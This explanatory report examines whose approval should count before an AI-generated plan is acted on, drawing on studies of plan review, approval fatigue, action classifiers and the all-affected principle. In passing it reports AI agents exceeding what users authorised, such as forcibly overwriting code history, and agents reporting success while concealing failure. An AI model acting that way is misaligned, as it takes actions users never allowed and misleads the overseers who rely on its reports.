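# Whose endorsement should count before an AI-generated plan is acted on

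## Plans, endorsement and the parties to a plan

An AI-generated plan is a set of steps that an AI system proposes to reach a goal, and that people, the system, or both then carry out. A travel itinerary, a series of changes to a company's software, or a new timetable for a city's buses can all be such plans. Before anyone acts on the plan, a person usually approves it, in most cases the one who gave the system its task. The plan may still affect many people who have never heard of it. Endorsement here means a party's considered judgement that a plan may go ahead or, once it is over, that it was right to go ahead. Whose endorsement should count is partly a question about software and human attention, and partly an old question in political philosophy about who may decide for whom.

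This report uses an invented example throughout. A city's transport authority asks an AI system to redesign its bus network, which 10,000 people ride. The system proposes Plan 1. The baseline is what would happen to each party without the plan. In this example, the current network would keep running unchanged.

| Riders | Number | Change for each rider, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
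| Line A | 6,000 | gain 10 minutes | +60,000 minutes |
| Line B | 3,000 | gain 2 minutes | +6,000 minutes |
| Line C | 1,000 | lose 25 minutes | −25,000 minutes |
| All | 10,000 | gain 4.1 minutes on average | +41,000 minutes |

Nine in ten riders gain something. A rider on line C who travels 250 days a year loses about 104 hours a year. The transport manager can approve Plan 1 without anyone else's approval.

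### Approving a plan, an action or a result

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). Each action uses one of the tools available to the agent (a language model that can operate other software) and starts from a particular state of the world. A safety requirement φ is a condition on the whole sequence, and a checker can test whether π satisfies φ before the plan runs, while it runs or afterwards. The definition is meant for software agents and fits a bus network less well, since people drive the buses. But in a bus network too, a sequence of actions can break a condition that no single action in it breaks.

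*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group head who lets an AI secretary handle her mail and diary. During one week, the secretary has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, either that the slot is full or that the topic is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them. A supervisor who cares about mentoring would reject that pattern if she saw it, but she could approve each refusal individually without noticing it.

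*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that asks users to approve single actions. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always counts as irreversible, so the system asks the user about it. Scrolling a page never does, so the system doesn't ask. Clicking a button might, so a second language model decides whether to ask. The user then approves or rejects that one operation, and isn't asked at that point whether the operations add up to something she wants.

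Neither level of approval can replace the other. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A person who inspects only the finished result can see what happened, but if the agent has already done something irreversible, asking for her approval is, in their words, "notification rather than control".

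A plan can also change before it is carried out. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how a system turns a request into an internal goal, then a plan, then calls to software tools, and finally a fully specified operation. A person may have approved something earlier in that chain than the operation that runs. For example, the transport manager might approve a route map, and the system might then use it to produce a timetable that makes riders miss their connections.

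Stopping bad actions one at a time seems a poor substitute for plan approval, though the evidence is thin. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a filter on agents handling transactions blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that the finding rests on a single study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls it impossible for humans to approve each action in a long chain. Developers therefore build approval gates, points at which the system must stop until a person says yes, and a plan is a natural place for one.

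### Two early pictures of plan oversight

Writers on AI safety were thinking about plan approval before products included it. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) posed it as a problem about a "Task AGI", a hypothetical general AI that pursues limited goals its user gives it and has no long-term strategy of its own. The user has to communicate the task, through examples, answers and instructions, so that the system can identify which outcomes would complete it and generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects, and so that the user can verify that the plan is acceptable by asking further questions.

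The last condition requires both that the plan be safe and that the user be in a position to know it is safe. The system need not learn everything about human values, only enough to have a rough idea of which resulting worlds the user would find acceptable. The user's opinion therefore sets the standard, and the user also checks the plan against it. Yudkowsky's entry also appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists the ability to query the user before and during the task as an advantage of such systems. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds the known difficulties, including choosing what to ask and not manipulating the person who answers.

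While at Oxford, Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model as an alternative to imagining advanced AI as one agent that plans in private and then acts. His model splits the work into roles. People give goals, as prompts, to several generative models, which produce many different plans. Independent critics, also AI systems, help to compare the plans, and most are discarded. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments, under budgets and schedules, while separate monitors watch the results and guide revisions. The plans are written descriptions that other parts of the system must be able to interpret, and Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. Safety is supposed to come from separating the roles, any of which a very capable model could fill. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he writes that "choice is a human function", with AI supplying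 evaluation and explanation.

A person who picks one plan out of eight, however, conveys at most three bits of information about what she wants (log₂ 8 = 3), and a bus network has thousands of details. She conveys more by sending a plan back with objections. The repeated review and revision in Drexler's model may therefore matter more than the selection itself.

Neither picture settles who should do the choosing. Yudkowsky writes of "the user" in the singular. Drexler gives the choice to humans in general, and leaves the alignment of human goals with one another for another occasion. Leaving the question open was reasonable, because both were asking whether anyone at all could keep control of a very capable planner, and who chooses becomes important only once somebody can. A transport manager who reads Plan 1, asks sharp questions and approves it has done all that either picture requires,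 even though the 1,000 riders on line C had no part in the decision.

### The parties

The principal is the person or organisation on whose instructions the AI system acts. The overseer, who may also be the principal, is the person whose job is to check the plan and who can stop it. The developer builds the system. An affected third party is someone other than the principal or overseer whose interests the plan affects. The facts usually determine who fills these roles. A relevant party is someone whose endorsement is needed, or must at least be given weight, before anyone may legitimately act on the plan, so calling someone a relevant party means taking a position on whose endorsement should count. The all-affected principle, for instance, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

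In the bus example, the transport authority is the principal. The manager acts for it and is also the overseer, a software company is the developer, and the riders are affected third parties.

Zhu and Cai build some of these distinctions into their description of an AI agent, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They separate U from the human operator who may approve or monitor on U's behalf. They also exclude affected people from U, because such people can bear the consequences without having delegated or operated anything. On this view, affected people need notice, a way to object and a remedy.

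*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents blur the line between user and overseer when they ask their users for approval. In ordinary use, then, the person checking the plan also wants its result, so she has a good reason to look for mistakes that would hurt her but a weaker one to look for harm to other people.

Developers seldom see an individual plan, but they shape what the approver sees. The Singapore Consensus makes developers responsible for building the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause. The organisations that deploy the agent then choose which forms of oversight suit their setting. Developers also have aims of their own. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. It counts a system as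 misaligned if the system disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for example by letting her shift burdens on to others, or favours society at the user's expense by unduly limiting her freedom for a collective goal. On this account, a plan may be unacceptable even if it satisfies the principal or benefits the public.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the documents, but only one clearly showed a way for anyone to contest an action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a deployed system may have safeguards that its documents omit. Still, the gap is consistent with their view that the party who grants permission is often not the party who needs a remedy. In their examples, a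 booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and access to a shared calendar does not give anyone authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

### Advance, retrospective and hypothetical endorsement

A party gives advance endorsement before anyone acts on the plan, and retrospective endorsement after the system or people have carried out all or part of it. A hypothetical endorsement is one that a party has not given but would give under stated conditions, such as full information.

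All three appear in the scheme that Baum and colleagues propose. The head of the research group sets out in advance the purposes, limits and values that are to govern her AI secretary, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did, judging it by what she "on reflection, would endorse". Her advance endorsement is a standing permission for a whole class of later actions, and she gives it before she can know that the secretary's refusals will fall on her students. Through the inspection she discovers this pattern, and also a commitment to mentoring that she had never written down.

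Advance endorsement gives people a chance to stop a plan, but they have to rely on a forecast. Retrospective endorsement is based on known results, but it comes too late to prevent them. Hypothetical endorsement is meant to correct for ignorance, which is attractive because actual preferences are often poor guides. Gabriel and colleagues note that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning scaled back to fit a person's circumstances. But nobody has actually given hypothetical endorsement, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimator may have an interest in the answer. If the transport manager says that line C's riders would accept Plan 1 once they saw the benefit to the whole city, she is predicting, perhaps correctly, a decision they have not made.

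### Three jobs for endorsement

People ask for endorsement for at least three reasons, and much confusion comes from treating one yes as if it served them all.

One purpose of endorsement is to catch errors. For this purpose, the value of an endorsement depends on the endorser's knowledge and attention, not her position. A good engineer from another city might do better than the manager. A program might do part of the work, but somebody still has to say what would count as a mistake, and the program needs that requirement in a form it can check. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

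Endorsement can also confer authority, permitting others to go ahead. Zhu and Cai list the principal's authority to make a request and the system's correct reading of it as separate links in the chain of safe delegation. The manager who signs Plan 1 unread has authorised it as far as her office allows but has caught no errors, whereas the visiting engineer who finds no fault in it has authorised nothing. The limits of the manager's authority are open to argument because, as Shi and DiFranzo insist, the delegator's consent does not settle the legitimacy of an action that changes another person's world. Gabriel and colleagues look for the source of authority in principles that come out of a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse. If the rules that gave a manager her power had that kind of backing, she could act alone without relying merely on her own say-so.

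The remaining purpose of endorsement is to respect the people the plan affects by treating them as entitled to a say, or at least to a justification, so asking them can matter even when their answer changes nothing. When the effects are small, a sceptic seems right to reply that riders want buses rather than consultations, and that a plan that treats them fairly respects them more than a questionnaire does. But twenty-five minutes a day is not small, and Zhu and Cai warn that a plan can succeed by every technical measure while placing its burdens unfairly.

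The manager's approval gives Plan 1 reasonably good authority, if the city has given her the power to approve it. She may also catch errors, depending on how closely she reads the plan. Her approval does little to respect the riders on line C, who know their own journeys better than she does and will bear the burden of the plan.

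## How plans are approved before they are acted on

The transport manager approves Plan 1 partway through a longer process. The system drafts the plan and shows it to her, and she questions, edits and approves it. The system then turns it into concrete actions, which software or people carry out. Mistakes can enter at any step, but she can stop them only where the system waits for her response.

### The steps at the gate

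*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) presents an assistant that separates planning from execution. The user gives it an everyday task, such as booking a flight, and a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo) drafts a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail. The user can reword, add, delete or split steps. When she has finished, the model converts each top-level step into a single call to a software tool, including dates, amounts and names. Before each call runs, she can approve it, request a new proposal with written feedback, or choose the tool and fill in the details herself. Afterwards she sees the result and can ask the assistant to try again.

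This assistant therefore has two approval gates, one for the plan and one for each action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, also has both. It can present a whole plan for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its earlier default, which was to ask before running a command or modifying a file.

| Step | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
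| Draft | The system turns a request into a plan | The system, within its developer's limits |
| Show | The system displays the plan, in full or in summary | The developer, by designing the display |
| Question | The user asks for reasons and alternatives | The user |
| Edit | The user changes steps or asks for changes | The user |
| Approve | Someone says yes or no to the plan | The user |
| Turn into actions | The system chooses tools, amounts, times and recipients | The system, sometimes with a check by the user |
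| Execute | Software or people act | The system, unless a person or a filter blocks it |

Normally, only the user who set the task approves anything, and affected third parties have no role in approval. If people carry out the plan, they give it some extra scrutiny. For example, a bus driver may notice that the plan allows three minutes for a connection that takes ten. But by then the manager has already approved the plan, and nobody has asked the driver to assess it.

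Products also leave out parts of the approval process. He and colleagues built a planning screen where users could edit the plan and see a list of available actions, but could not ask the model why it had chosen a step. In Yudkowsky's early description of plan approval, the user learned that a plan was safe by asking such questions.

### What makes an approval valid

A yes is worth little as a check unless the person giving it has information, understanding, time and real power to refuse.

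How well a manager is informed depends partly on what the display leaves out. "The average rider gains 4.1 minutes a day" is a true summary of Plan 1, but a manager who read only that line would not learn that 1,000 people lose 25 minutes. Showing her everything doesn't solve the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that an agent produces reasoning, tool calls, revised plans and messages to other agents faster than a person can read them, and that some agents have reported success while concealing a failure. Baum and colleagues sensibly hold that a record has to be manageable for the particular person who must inspect it, so a million justifications that no human can read would fail even if all of them were correct.

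Understanding a plan requires knowledge of its subject, and general experience with AI is a poor substitute. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automatic assistants put more trust in the one being tested, but were slightly worse at telling whether it had carried out the task correctly. Fluent writing also makes plans harder to judge, because people tend to take it as a sign of accuracy.

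A reviewer also needs enough time to check the plan. If she spends as long on a 200-step plan as on a five-step one, she is probably not reading the long one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that organisations watch for this pattern.

A reviewer may lack the power to refuse a plan even when there is a "reject" button. A manager whose bonus depends on launching the new network by September is formally able to refuse Plan 1, but she is under pressure to approve it. The same paper therefore proposes removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and having the plan checked by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. Some laws require overseers to be competent and able to intervene, but a legal requirement alone doesn't ensure that a tired overseer pays attention.

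All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough should depend on the stakes. A person approving a change to an alarm clock, for example, doesn't need hours to review it.

### How execution departs from the plan

Even a careful approval covers only what the approver saw. In the experiment by He and colleagues, one task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The model put both transactions into a single step of its plan. A human reader would find nothing odd in that, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so one of the transactions never happened. None of the participants who had to take the plan as drafted got the right result.

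For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but when carrying it out the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. These trips came out right 3% to 6% of the time when no one checked the assistant's actions, and 22% or 23% of the time when users checked each one.

Across all the tasks, the assistant succeeded 1.8% of the time with the worst plans, 59% with middling ones and 66.7% with the best. Success almost always required a decent plan, but a third of the best plans still failed in execution. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current models probably follow their plans more closely, but they must still turn written steps into operations and can make errors in doing so.

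*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. These shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually harmless, but they fail when the agent departs from its written plan, which is what a reviewer is there to catch.

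An approval can also go out of date. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a paper from a security company in Chengdu, notes that evidence may expire and rules may change before an approved action runs. Suppose the manager approves Plan 1 in March based on January's passenger counts, and a large school opens on line C in April. The facts that made the plan acceptable to her have now changed.

The paper's remedy is to attach permission to one exact, fully specified action. Just before the action runs, a program computes

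Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π).

Here x is the action with every detail filled in, and I is a record of what the user intended. K stands for the organisation's fixed rules and P for its day-to-day rules, which may add requirements to K but can't weaken them. Ev is the evidence, Ctx the circumstances and t the time. The result is a decision d, a reason code r, and a derivation π that a separate program can check. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence never counts in favour of the action. An approval can produce a single-use permission, but if anything relevant changes before the action is taken, the system has to decide again. In each of 100 trials with simulated money transfers, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at once and exactly one succeeded.

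This would deal with stale approvals and altered actions. It would not show that I captures what the user wanted, as the paper acknowledges, so a system could follow I faithfully and still act on a misunderstanding.

The opposite error is to treat earlier approval as covering a new action. Anthropic built a classifier model to allow or block proposed actions and tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user authorised. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had flagged the action as dangerous but then wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the agent had forcibly overwritten the code's history. A human assistant can make the same mistake by taking a manager's request to "sort out line C" as agreement to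 close it.

### How well people review

The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people may not notice a bad plan even when they have enough information and time. It analysed 248 participants, recruited online, in four groups. One group (63 people) accepted both the plan and its execution without changes, another (64) checked only the actions, a third (61) edited only the plan, and the last (60) did both. Everyone worked through the same six tasks in a simulated environment. The model's plans for setting alarms, booking a flight and the trip to Japan were sound, while those for the currency exchange, a credit card payment and a television repair had faults.

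After each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored the answer as

CT = 𝟙(trusts the plan, and quality = 5) + 𝟙(distrusts the plan, and quality < 5).

Quality runs from 1 to 5, and 𝟙(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A participant therefore gets a point for trusting a sound plan or distrusting a faulty one. The average score was about 0.50 in all four groups. Half the plans were sound, so a participant who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50.

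Among the people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the faulty plans. The rank correlation between trust and plan quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Trust was more strongly related to how risky a task felt (−0.293), falling as perceived risk rose. Participants apparently reacted more to a plan's subject than to its faults.

Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing helped some people with the currency exchange, where a few split the overloaded step and 10% to 13% of those who could edit got the right result. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. The alarm was set correctly 89% to 95% of the time when users left its plan alone, and 75% to 82% of the time when they could edit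 it. Over all six tasks, people involved in both planning and execution got 56% right, against 54% for people involved in neither, which is no real difference. Those involved in both also found the work more demanding.

The participants were paid, but they handled imaginary money, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Someone moving her own savings would presumably look more carefully. Still, the faults were fairly ordinary, and most participants missed them.

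*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was a much smaller study in which reviewers did better. Each of 30 participants judged eight plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Two plans came from a traditional search program that was always right. The other six came from three versions of a planner built on the language model GPT-4o, and half of those six were wrong. Participants correctly judged an average of 1.52 of the plain version's two plans, or 76%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

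The puzzle is unusually easy to check because the rules, the starting position and the goal are all on the screen, and a patient person can follow the robot move by move. Plan 1 is harder to check because its faults may lie in facts missing from the plan, such as who rides line C and why.

A second version of the planner came with explanations, and accuracy rose to 1.76, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.020). This is weak evidence for explaining plans to the people who approve them, because participants in this condition gave their verdict after learning whether the plan was right, whereas with the plain planner they judged beforehand. Even with that knowledge, 12% of their verdicts were wrong. The third version let people pick a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. Their average trust ended at 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the plain planner,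 while accuracy was lower, at 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant in so small a sample. If this pattern holds up, letting people ask for changes makes them more confident in a plan without making them better at judging it.

Figures from actual use come mainly from the companies that sell these systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post gave 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic used the data on its own product to justify replacing most of the prompts with its classifier.

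The gap between the 97% and the 39% suggests that users have opinions about plans in a way they don't about individual commands. The 97% approval rate for commands isn't proof of carelessness, because if one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The 39% figure for plans doesn't show that people reject the right ones. They may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds about the task, and He and colleagues found people quite willing to alter plans that needed no changes.

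Anthropic tested whether human reviewers catch dangerous commands by planting one in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and didn't tell them which behaviour was under observation. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier had let through. Using both would have caught 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

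Some limitations weaken this result slightly. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, and the commands were obviously destructive ones that the classifier is designed to block. On the 52 real cases of overreach, the classifier's catch rate was lower, at 83%. The test also covered only single commands, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would have judged a plan. But these limitations can't account for the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%, which shows that people clicking through prompts are poor at noticing dangerous commands.

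### Standing permissions

Many users have replaced approval prompts with standing permissions, which are rules that approve a whole class of actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

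Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions run in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. A user who never changes the setting has in effect given the agent very wide permission, and may not have noticed.

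Baum and colleagues argued in 2026 that a person who gives permission in advance can still be exercising oversight. They point out that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of handing over the work, while reviewing the overall pattern comes too late to prevent harm. People who run automated factories have faced this dilemma for decades. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. As machines do more, monitoring becomes harder and the supervisor's useful work moves to the beginning and end of this sequence. Managers of people similarly set goals and limits and then judge the results.

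Employees pick up their employer's unwritten priorities through training and conversation, but an AI agent can't be relied on to do so, so the person who delegates to it must write her priorities down. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda. An example is the purposes, limits, values and stopping conditions that the research group head set for her AI secretary. They consider setting and revising such an agenda to be oversight in the full sense, because it shapes what the system does and because she has to answer for what she wrote.

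For the bus network, an agenda might set shorter journeys as the purpose, forbid changes to school services, and say that no group of riders should lose heavily for the convenience of the rest. It might also require the system to stop and ask if any line's riders would lose more than ten minutes a day. Plan 1 would then have come back to the manager with line C marked, so she could have considered the loss to its riders without having to find it in a timetable.

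An agenda of this kind is very different from a rule that allows all Python programs. That rule has no purpose, guiding considerations or stopping condition, and its limit excludes almost nothing. Most of the standing permissions that Anthropic counted are like that rule. They would fail the test set by Baum and colleagues, who insist that merely following a procedure isn't oversight and that nobody should deploy a system that can't be properly overseen.

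The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on foresight. The research group head in the example discovered her commitment to her students only after the AI secretary had turned them away. A written limit also has no effect unless the system follows it, so Baum and colleagues want technical barriers as well as good instructions. Even so, the proposal has the practical advantage of letting a manager think once, with her colleagues and without a deadline, about what she would refuse. She is more likely to have information, understanding and time then than at the 200th prompt of the afternoon.

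### Fatigue and the placing of gates

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who answer the same kind of prompt all day stop reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. Over months, they also lose the skills they need to judge the work, because the agent now does it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine handles more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare case where she must step in. The paper adds a feedback loop specific to trained models. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, approvals from tired reviewers teach the model to produce plans that are easy to skim and sound confident, which then get even less scrutiny.

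There is good evidence for the short-term part of this. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The evidence for long-term loss of skill is weaker because it comes largely from self-reports and from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. People may also adapt to agents as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine gives its users something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while a long plan is running. That is a fair point about how hard the task is, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

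The usual reply to the pessimists is to have fewer gates and put them in better places. An international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 arrived at a similar principle. Under it, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and developers may relax the requirements for an agent that has shown itself reliable. Singapore's own government framework for agents suggests that a person decide in four cases: when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches a limit the user has set. The pessimists agree with much of this. Their paper also recommends asking for approval only at consequential steps, and letting the agent finish a unit of work so that a person can review related changes together. The two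 sides disagree about whether these measures would be enough.

People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. This fits the case for fewer gates, since people push back more when the question is worth asking. Fatigue can't explain the whole difference, though, because a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command does. The experiment with planted commands also suggests that fewer gates would solve only part of the problem. Testers who were still fresh caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue lowered that to 5%, so rest would recover only the difference. The remaining misses come from what the reviewer sees and knows, and perhaps from how much she cares.

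Bainbridge's irony also counts against the reply. Someone consulted once a week will be less tired than someone who answers prompts all day, but she will also know less about what the agent has been doing. Some of the remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* address this. A reviewer can write down her own view before she sees the agent's plan, so that the plan doesn't influence it. She can do some of the work herself now and then to stay in practice. Her employer can plant errors in plans to see whether she finds them, as Anthropic did with commands. However, people tend to dislike tools that slow them down, and a record of how well each employee reviews is also a form of surveillance.

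The reply seems right about routine commands, where constant prompts wear people out and catch almost nothing. People are better at judging plans, because they can ask what a plan is for and whom it will hurt. To find out how well its reviewers do this, an organisation has to plant errors and count how many they find, since reviewers can reject plans often without judging them well.

Some users already decide for themselves which of an agent's actions need their approval. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed employees at three companies that use auto mode for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets the agent write his own code freely but goes back to approving its actions manually when it reviews a colleague's code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each command by hand when the work involves live systems. A manager at Garner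 Health has set the agent not to send messages to other people without asking him. Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts on its own site, so the accounts can't show what most users do.

Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If people go back to manual approval for their most dangerous work, some of that difference would appear even if both methods were equally safe.

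### Other people's consent

The three employees in Vorwerck's account take more care when the agent's work reaches other people, but the colleague who receives the message, or whose code the agent reviews, hasn't approved anything. Anthropic's engineering post gives a clearer example. A user told the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been someone else's. Even if the user had carefully reviewed and approved that command, the job's owner would not have agreed to it. Auto mode has rules against changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. These rules are valuable because they protect the owner, but nobody asks for the owner's approval.

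Suppose the transport manager reviews Plan 1 as well as anyone could. She has the complete figures, has ridden line C herself, and takes a week to decide, and her superiors would accept a refusal. The timetable matches the plan exactly. She judges that the gains are worth the losses on line C and approves the plan. There are no errors left to correct, but the riders on line C still bear a loss that someone else accepted on their behalf.

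The city may have given the manager authority to decide for the riders on line C. Baum and colleagues want affected people to at least be able to contest what an agent does, and they point out that this takes recognised standing and the resources to use it, which no inspection tool can provide. Whether the riders are owed a veto, a hearing or only an explanation depends on what makes someone a relevant party to the plan.

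## Deciding who counts as a relevant party

Plan 1 affects other people besides the riders on line C, and nobody asked them either. Suppose the new line A runs every six minutes down Mill Road, where 400 people live and no bus has run before, and the city bans parking there to make room. The plan also changes the shifts of 150 drivers and costs each of the city's 200,000 taxpayers about one euro more a year. The next town still has no bus link to the city, although the same buses could have provided one.

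The simplest test of who counts is authority or ownership. The transport authority owns the buses and has the legal power to run them, so under this test its manager's approval is enough. Taxpayers have only an indirect say, through the council they elect. The test is easy to apply, and everybody knows in advance who decides. But it leaves out what the authority owes to the people it decides for. The main rival tests are based on the idea that people who bear the consequences of a decision have some claim of their own.

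### Everyone affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form for governments. He thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might have absurd results, such as giving more votes to people who pay more tax. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

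Under the principle, the riders, the drivers and the residents of Mill Road clearly count as relevant parties to Plan 1. The taxpayers' one euro is probably too little to count, because most versions require a significant effect. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) describes one such version, in which competent adults have an equal right to take part in a decision if and only if it is likely to affect their interests significantly. He adds that only harms can create this right, and that disapproving of how other people live shouldn't count as a harm.

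On that reading, the position of line A's 6,000 riders depends on the baseline. Compared with the current network, Plan 1 harms none of them. But if the manager rejects the plan, each rider misses out on ten minutes a day.

Deciding who counts as a relevant party is an instance of what the political scientist Frederick Whelan called the boundary problem in 1983. Democratic theory explains how a group should govern itself but offers little guidance on who belongs to the group. The group can't settle this by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote, as the British lawyer Ivor Jennings pointed out in 1956.

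Supporters of the all-affected principle hoped to escape this regress by finding out whom a decision affects and giving those people the say. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can find this out in time. His argument, which Lagerspetz reconstructs, goes like this when applied to the buses:

1. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. Plan 1 lengthens journeys on line C. A different plan might leave line C alone and use the spare buses to link the next town to the city.
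2. What is decided depends on who decides. Line A's riders would presumably choose Plan 1, and people in the next town would choose the link.
3. So nobody can list the people whom the decision affects until somebody has made it, which is too late to give them a say.
4. The obvious repair is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. If both plans are on the table, the next town now has a say.
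5. But somebody also chose which options to put on the table. The money could have paid for a swimming pool, or a hospital abroad. To be consistent, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible option might affect.

Goodin accepts the conclusion that, in principle, we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". He concedes that this is wildly impractical and suggests looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest.

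Lagerspetz replies that the principle can no longer determine who should vote, which is what people wanted it for. If the whole world can't vote on Plan 1, it doesn't follow that the nation should vote on it rather than the city, because the reasons against asking the world may also apply to the nation. Another principle is needed to choose between them.

That seems a good objection to using the principle to draw up an electorate, but the principle has more modest versions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests. Counting only probable effects would keep the foreign hospital out of a debate about buses, but it wouldn't fully remove the circularity, since what is probable depends partly on who is deciding. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* restricts the principle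 to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives.

Fung and Gray describe an even weaker use of the principle, in which serious harm to someone who had no way to influence a decision is a reason to investigate. The real fault may turn out to be something else, such as the violation of a basic right. Used this way, the principle would flag line C for investigation without anyone having to define who gets a vote on a bus timetable.

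Goodin thinks including too many people is a harmless mistake, because people with nothing at stake would either stay at home or vote more or less at random, and random votes cancel out. Lagerspetz tests this on a case with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted by tossing coins, their votes wouldn't cancel exactly. The typical gap between the two sides would be about 1,000 votes (the square root of a million), so the 1,000 affected people, voting as one, would lose about 16% of the time.

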